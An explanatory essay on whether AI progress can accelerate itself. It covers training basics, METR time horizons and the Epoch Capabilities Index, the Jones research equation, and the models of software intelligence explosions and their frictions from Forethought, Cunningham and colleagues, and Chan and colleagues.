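# More data, more delegated work: whether AI progress can feed on itself and speed up technology

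## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get better when developers train them on more useful data, and better systems can take over more of people's work, including the work of building the next AI system. Some researchers argue that this makes a loop. On their account the loop could speed up progress in AI, then in technology generally, and so raise the average quality of life. The argument has five links:

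1. More useful data makes AI systems more capable.
2. People give more capable systems larger and less closely specified tasks.
3. Some of those tasks improve AI itself, or produce more useful data for it.
4. Faster progress in AI speeds up other technology.
5. People live better as a result.

Each link can hold even if the others fail. A company may have a system that could do a researcher's job but keep the researcher because regulation requires it or because firms change slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore distinguish "automatability" from automation. AI could also become very good at making AI cheaper to train while staying mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and find it plausible, because a computer can easily check whether a new algorithm runs faster but not,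 say, whether a business plan is any good. New technology may also do little for the average person if it is expensive or solves problems that few people have.

AI systems can also improve AI without adding data, by finding more efficient ways to train models. Cunningham and colleagues put this route at the core of their model. A shortage of data would therefore weaken the feedback loop but might not stop it.

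Companies already use AI to build AI. The AI company Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software, as Salvaggio notes in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, so we can't tell from that share alone how much AI speeds research up.

### How developers train a model

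Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Understanding AI*, a programmer's introduction, likens them to knobs. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and after each attempt the training program turns the knobs slightly to make the right word more probable. Developers then show the model many examples of tasks with correct responses, a step that a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center calls instruction tuning.

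A further stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or code that must pass tests. When an attempt succeeds, training strengthens the patterns of writing that led to it. A set of such problems with its automatic grader is called a practice environment. Salvaggio credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent improvement in coding and maths. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls these subjects natural targets because answers are easy to check. The method is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear.

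Training data means everything a model learns from in these stages: text, images, recordings, practice tasks and the feedback on its attempts. Synthetic data is training data made by AI systems rather than people. The first link specifies "useful" data because another copy of a web page the model has already seen teaches it almost nothing, while a few thousand well-made problems slightly beyond its current ability may teach it a lot.

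Compute is computing power, which developers count in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, an explainer from a campaign site, gives about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations for training models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Companies also need compute to run finished models and test research ideas, so they have to divide their chips among the three uses.

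Better methods improve algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year on average.

### Steps and goals

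When a programmer asks an AI system to "write this function", meaning a small block of code with one job, the programmer has already done most of the thinking by finding the part of the program that needs work, choosing a fix and describing it. If the request is instead to "make this system faster", the AI has to measure which parts are slow, guess at causes, try a fix, check that nothing else broke, and drop the idea if it doesn't work.

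Delegation means giving an AI system a goal and letting it work out the steps. It is higher-level when the goal is larger and less closely specified. "Find a better way to train the next model" is a much higher-level goal than "make this system faster", and delegating that kind of goal would let AI progress feed on itself. An AI that needs an instruction for every step can work no faster than a person can write them, whereas one person can delegate many goals at once, though they still have to check the results.

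Programmers went through a milder version of this change decades ago, when they stopped writing each processor instruction and began using higher-level languages. But the software that translates those languages follows fixed rules, while a model given a broad goal makes choices that nobody wrote down.

Salvaggio describes an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents (models with tools, acting over many steps) the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers then graded the attempts. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing which hypotheses to test, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed. Newer models may do better, but these are abilities an agent needs when it is given a goal rather than a single step.

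### Two measures of capability

Capability has no natural unit. Two measures dominate the debate, and both have gaps that matter for the argument.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed measuring AI against human working time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the tasks take humans. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

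A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works; agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

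The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people METR times start without prior context, like new hires. Most jobs, by contrast, involve colleagues, history and unclear aims. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, put them 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software. According to the same note, an X-hour horizon does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than X hours, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better.

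The individual figures are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

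METR tried to fill some of the gaps in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness affects the feedback loop through which AI would speed up its own progress.

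The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a score, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks to compare models from different years. It works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them, and models that do well on the harder ones score higher. The units are arbitrary, as with IQ. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

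The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score, and a specialised model may score low while being excellent in its own field. Equal increases in the index may not mean equal gains in anything people care about. Epoch AI reports that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of time horizon, and some forecasters now convert index scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies saw in their own work. Naam is a commentator comparing two quite different sets of tasks, so the multiples are rough, but Kwa and colleagues had also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

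### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. Developers have since made a lot of progress by training machines on data instead.

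"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be smaller still. If every gain were half the size of the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first gain. More generally, Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input holds the process back.

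Good's machine also outdoes people at everything before the loop begins, whereas the present-day argument starts earlier, with AI that does part of the research. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, a term that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. They use the term for anything from a technology that helps a little with its own development to complete automation of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether progress accelerates.

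Economists came to the question through models in which research produces technology. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which the pace of new discoveries depends on the number of researchers and on what they already know. Existing knowledge can speed up discovery by providing better tools, or slow it down because the easy discoveries have already been made. The record in industries from agriculture to semiconductors suggests that it slows discovery, since steady progress has taken ever more research effort. AI changes the model because it is a product of research that can do some of the research. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out conditions under which this kind of automation could make economic growth accelerate. The strength of such a feedback loop depends on the strengths of all its links multiplied together, so one weak link weakens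 the whole loop.

### Speed-up, acceleration and explosion

"AI will speed up AI" can mean several things. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the initial jump in pace when AI takes over the research from any acceleration afterwards. The growth rates below are invented, for a fixed number of people and chips.

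| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Level at the end (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 161 |
| One-time speed-up | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 228 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 10% | 13% | 17% | 22% | 29% | 229 |
| Intelligence explosion | 10% | 30% | 90% | 270% | 810% | about 9,150 |

A speed-up is a rise in the pace of progress, and it may happen once and stop. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs. The two cases in the table reach almost the same level after five years and can be told apart only by the direction of their growth rates. Real evidence can be just as ambiguous. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration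 to AI help with writing code, though "with substantial uncertainty". The doubled pace could be a one-time speed-up or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. A company that keeps hiring and buying chips can also show a rising growth rate with no help from the loop.

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses many years of AI progress into a short time. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical definition, in which capabilities become infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. No physical process can keep doubling this way indefinitely. Forethought expects any acceleration to flatten out as it nears physical limits, but how far it would go before then remains open.

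Experts at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how quickly AI will automate AI research and how much that will matter. Some researchers expect runaway progress from AI research alone, with AI systems writing better AI software that runs on roughly the chips that already exist. Others think acceleration will come through the whole economy, as revenue from AI pays for more chips and data, and AI eventually helps to design and build the chips. Sceptics expect gradual progress because they think scarce data, slow experiments, limited computing power and the need for human judgement will limit the overall pace.

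## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

All three groups accept that better AI helps people make better AI. They disagree about how strong the effect is, which matters because a feedback loop can sustain growth without accelerating it.

Forethought gives the example of a system that puts a tenth of its output back in as input. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, two go back in and the inputs grow by 1%. When the inputs reach 400, growth is still 1% if they produce 40 units, because four go back in. Growth rises to 2% if they produce 80 units and falls to 0.75% if they produce 30. Output rises and feeds back into the inputs in all three cases, but growth speeds up only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

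Human population growth accelerated in this way for a long time. By Forethought's rough figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, but also more people thinking of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, so a feedback loop can accelerate for most of two millennia and then stop accelerating.

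### The research equation

The 1995 model by Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, puts the same test into an equation:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. R is research effort: people, AI systems doing research, and compute for experiments. (A full version also has a constant, which only sets the units.)

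The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

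growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so the next doubling takes 41% longer.

A fixed team therefore slows down. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8, and doubling the cumulative effort improves efficiency by about 74%. While people do the research, progress can continue without slowing even if r is below 1, provided companies keep hiring and buying chips fast enough.

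### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. R then rises in proportion to A, so A can take its place in the equation:

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent in the second line is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Progress therefore accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

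Replacing R with A needs care, because A measures how cheaply developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how cheaply they can run one. The derivation therefore assumes that both costs fall together. It also assumes that AI has completely replaced human researchers, and that a larger number of AI researchers can work with the same compute for experiments. Because the derivation counts only extra researchers and not smarter ones, Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but this holds only if the need for experiments doesn't slow the research.

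The table below assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | about 30 months | about 45 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
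| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 months | 5.3 months | 7.5 months | about 56 months | about 167 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. The fading loop takes less than twice as long as the accelerating one to reach that point, and the accelerating loop's growth rate has only doubled by then. The gap is much larger by the twentieth doubling, which the accelerating loop reaches in under four years and the fading one in nearly fourteen.

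The fading loop is also much faster than no loop. If research effort stayed fixed after a four-month first doubling, ten doublings would take about 25 years instead of 56 months. So r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a period of very rapid progress. Much depends on the loop's starting speed. The factor of 700 that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026 equals a doubling roughly every nine months, so starting with a four-month doubling means assuming that handing research to AI has already more than doubled the pace.

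### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the top row of the table, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 60 months in total. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite after five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use such equations think the equations may fit well for a while, perhaps over a huge range of efficiency, and then stop fitting.

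Ord argues that the equations leave out the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop. Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If every turn takes at least a month, at most 60 turns fit into five years, and 60 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large each is.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast on the new machines. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and after four years the speed is infinite. This works only if factories can turn out each new generation of chips in ever less time, with no minimum.

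Some loops can already run in seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an agent good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Other loops are slower, because better training methods take months to find and apply, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

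Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress starts at the steady rate that human researchers achieve, then accelerates while AI takes over the work and the generation time shrinks. When the generation time can shrink no further, progress would continue at a much faster but steady rate, and finally flatten out near some ceiling. The ceiling could lie well below the physical limits of computing, for example if the available training data contains too little about some skills.

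According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, evidence that a system gets better at improving itself over a few generations does not show that it will keep doing so. A large gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and checking improvements may come to require more resources.

### Links multiply and loops add

In the simple derivation, a 1% rise in efficiency produces 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and draw AI progress as a diagram with arrows from each input to whatever it affects. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the affected quantity when the input rises by 1%.

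Algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further algorithmic progress by two routes. One is the direct effect of existing knowledge on discovery, which has a strength of 1−β in Jones's equation. The other is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and efficiency growth accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

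With β at 0.5, the direct route contributes 0.5. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 1%, and that a 1% rise in capability raises the pace of research by 0.6%. The core loop then contributes 0.6, and the total is 1.1, which matches the accelerating case in the table. If either link in the core loop becomes half as strong, the loop contributes only 0.3, the total drops to 0.8, and progress fades.

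Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a product of three factors: r, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. An r above 1 is enough only if the other two factors multiply to at least 1. Their product may be well below 1 while AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the product of all three factors below the threshold so far.

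In the diagram, training data affects the pace of research only through capability, which also depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A data shortage would therefore weaken the loop indirectly, because better algorithms would raise capability less with little new data to train on. If the shortage halved that gain, the core loop would weaken from 0.6 to 0.3, as in the example above.

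Data can also strengthen the loop. In a fuller version of the diagram, more capable AI raises economic output, a larger economy generates more data, and the data makes AI more capable. An AI system that writes good practice tasks for its successor would add a shorter route, from capability to data and back, and so increase the loop's total strength.

The diagram treats data and algorithms as separate inputs, which is open to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge arguing that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, much of the efficiency gains in the model are already gains from better data, and the loop depends on data more than the single arrow shows. They also cite work by Anson Ho and others that suggests instead that most new algorithms let a model get more out of the data it has, so a shortage of data need not hold progress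 back.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration by splitting capability into two kinds. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, and it feeds back into research. Broad capability raises economic output but, in this version of the model, does not feed back into research. The loop can therefore pass the threshold whatever happens to broad capability.

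Suppose the total strength of the loop is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capability 0.2% less responsive to further gains. The figure for broad capability is then 1.1 minus 0.2, or 0.9, so its growth slows even as algorithms improve ever faster. Responsiveness might fall this way if ordinary training is enough to make AI better than people at optimising code, but there is too little data on other practical skills. Ord similarly worries that in fields with no clean way of grading the work, even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of AI system good at that work.

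The two kinds of capability are linked in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of coding and mathematics. An AI system that is good only at optimising algorithms might even discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

The choice of measure can make a narrow gain look like a general one. Imagine that an AI system fails at one task in ten, later at one in a hundred, and finally at none. Its success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 100%, while the average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to infinity. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Algorithmic efficiency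 has a more natural unit, since halving the compute needed for a given result means the same thing at any level. But it only measures compute use, and Ord notes that a model of how efficiency rises is not yet a model of how intelligence rises.

An acceleration can also stop because AI improves only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each costing $50 million, and that AI can make only one of them cheaper. Halving the cost of that step cuts the total from $100 million to $75 million, so the same money buys 33% more training. Halving it again brings a further 20% gain, and a third halving brings 11%. Even if the step became free, the total would still be $50 million, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

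A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea takes far more.

A METR experiment fits this pattern. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns held up much better as spending rose. The agent's results come from a single run, so they illustrate how a burst of progress can end but don't show how far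 a newer agent would get.

### Several weak loops together

Research in areas other than algorithms also improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. In this model, feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can accelerate when combined.

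In an example with invented numbers, AI does the research in two sectors, software and chip design. In each sector β is 0.5 and λ is 0.3, so r is 0.6, well below 1. Better software and better chips both make it possible to run more AI researchers, who work on improving both.

| | Faster software progress | Faster chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% better software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| From 1% better chips | 0.3% | 0.8% |

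Each 0.8 combines 0.5 from the sector's existing knowledge and 0.3 from the extra AI researchers. If software improves while chips stay the same, the strength of the loop is 0.8 and progress fades. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 81 months. If both sectors improve by 1% together, the pace in each rises by 0.8% plus 0.3%, or 1.1%. That is more than the initial 1% improvement, so growth accelerates. With the same four-month first doubling, ten doublings in each sector take about 30 months.

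The figure of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. For some mixes of improvements, the table gives a response in the same proportions as the original mix, scaled by a multiplier. The dominant eigenvalue is the largest of these multipliers. Here, an equal improvement in both sectors is such a mix, and the response is 1.1 times as large. In the general model, with any number of sectors, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1.

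Cunningham and colleagues derive a simpler test for two sectors. Each sector on its own falls short of 1 by 0.2, and 0.2 times 0.2 is 0.04. Each sector's effect on the other is 0.3, and 0.3 times 0.3 is 0.09. Growth accelerates because 0.09 is larger than 0.04. If better chips sped up software research by only 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the second product would be 0.03 and growth in both sectors would fade. Growth would also fade if chips did nothing for software, however much software helped chip design, because the second product would be zero.

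As a shortcut, Forethought adds up the r values of the separate loops and checks whether the total exceeds 1. In this example the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the shortcut gives the right answer because every improvement adds to the same pool of AI researchers, who serve both sectors. The example ignores delays, though. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips and a company installs them.

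Economic output can add to the feedback in the same way. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more research, compute and data. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the core loop and the economic loops add up, and progress again accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. A core loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself but accelerate with another 0.4 from the economic loops. One of the economic loops doesn't involve better algorithms. AI raises output, the output pays for more training compute or data, and these make AI more capable. Output can mean that of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

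Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI took over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as the remaining tasks were automated quickly enough. Ord's argument implies that growth could never become infinite if there is a minimum generation time, though it could still accelerate for a long time before that limit took hold.

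Automating research may also matter less to the wider economy than automating production. In their review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automated production would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automated research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

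## The view that AI research alone can set off runaway progress

AI research consists mostly of thinking and writing code, so AI systems could take it over before they can do most physical work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to expect this. Results in AI research and development (R&D) are often easy to measure, a company that automates the work gains an edge over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. By Anthropic's count, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

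Once AI can do all of the research, a company can run many copies of its best researcher. Better algorithms then make each copy more capable and let the same chips run more copies. The company can use a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. People who hold this view call the result a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except the chips: model designs, training methods, the tools around the models, and training data.

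### From dozens of researchers to millions

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that an AI system can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and they hold the number of chips constant to see whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

Such a system would enlarge the research workforce enormously. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in "double digits". Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents used in one set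 of tests on research tasks of up to eight hours. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the number would fall to 200,000, which is still far more than the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

To judge how much all these researchers would help, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, with a tenth as many human researchers, or researchers who work at a tenth of the speed. They think progress would slow dramatically. That is plausible, but with a fixed number of chips, losing nine researchers in ten could slow progress more than having ten times as many would speed it up.

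The larger workforce would make progress jump, but progress would keep getting faster only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling of efficiency about every six months, a figure between two other estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, though this leaves out improvements to models after the main stage of training. A separate, informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability halved every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson judge that research effort, which they measure by the number of researchers in the field, has probably grown more slowly than efficiency,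 and that r is therefore probably above 1.

The result depends on the record used. Image recognition took about 15 months per doubling, and close to half of the types of computer algorithm in a wider survey hardly improved over several decades. Eth and Davidson give language models the most weight because automated researchers will probably be built on them.

Eth and Davidson see two remaining obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They argue that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs and shorten training runs. They call these workarounds plausible but accept that both obstacles would slow progress.

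Data could be a further obstacle. Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, has argued that AI will need a lot of real-world data and that this will limit its speed. Davidson is less worried about AI research itself. He told Transformer that the relevant data is mainly examples of how people do AI research, which AI companies produce themselves. His argument doesn't apply to AI systems that need data from hospitals or factories, so it supports faster progress in AI research better than faster progress in technology generally.

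### A simulation of the loop

An explosion could still be small. Davidson and Houlden estimate its size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much research labour, while its chips stay the same. Their simulation has three main inputs:

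- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. They use 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1. Because compute for experiments is fixed, this r counts only the gains from extra research labour.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much more efficient it can become before no further improvement is possible. They use a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶.

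Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in efficiency every three months, so with the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. The length of each later doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p reflects the loss from researchers working in parallel. The simulation lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

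Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress and more chips for the other half, so with chips fixed, three years of AI progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. The middle column below gives their results. The right-hand column is a simple calculation of what the same initial speed-ups would produce if the pace then stayed constant and software could improve without limit.

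| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance in the simulation | Chance from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years, within one year | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years, within one year | about 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years, within four months | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years, within four months | about 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that fade or approach the limit. It matters more over shorter periods, and about doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months. The 60% figure therefore depends mostly on the belief that handing research to AI would cause a large one-time speed-up, and someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept it.

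Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues revisited the argument in September 2026. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe the same loop and name four frictions that could stop it: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

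They base their estimate of diminishing returns on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Averaging the three fields, they use 1.40 for λ, the response of progress to research effort, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

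This calculation is conservative in one way, because it starts from today's pace without any initial jump from millions of new researchers. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of what happens when researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 44 months, so r alone doesn't determine how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic.

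Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Davidson discusses a related worry in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some new algorithms help little in small models and a lot in large ones. Part of past algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips, and such progress would slow if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

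Data is a smaller problem for AI research than for many other fields, according to Chan and colleagues. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. However, an AI agent working on AI can change a training method, run it and quickly see whether the result improved, while feedback in biology is slower and noisier.

They have less to say about the other two frictions. For hard-to-automate tasks, they cite an economic model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will resist automation. The other friction is that training runs can take three months or more. A company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though it is unclear how far that can go. Overall, they consider an explosion consistent with the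 evidence and think AI's help with research has not yet been large enough to start one.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

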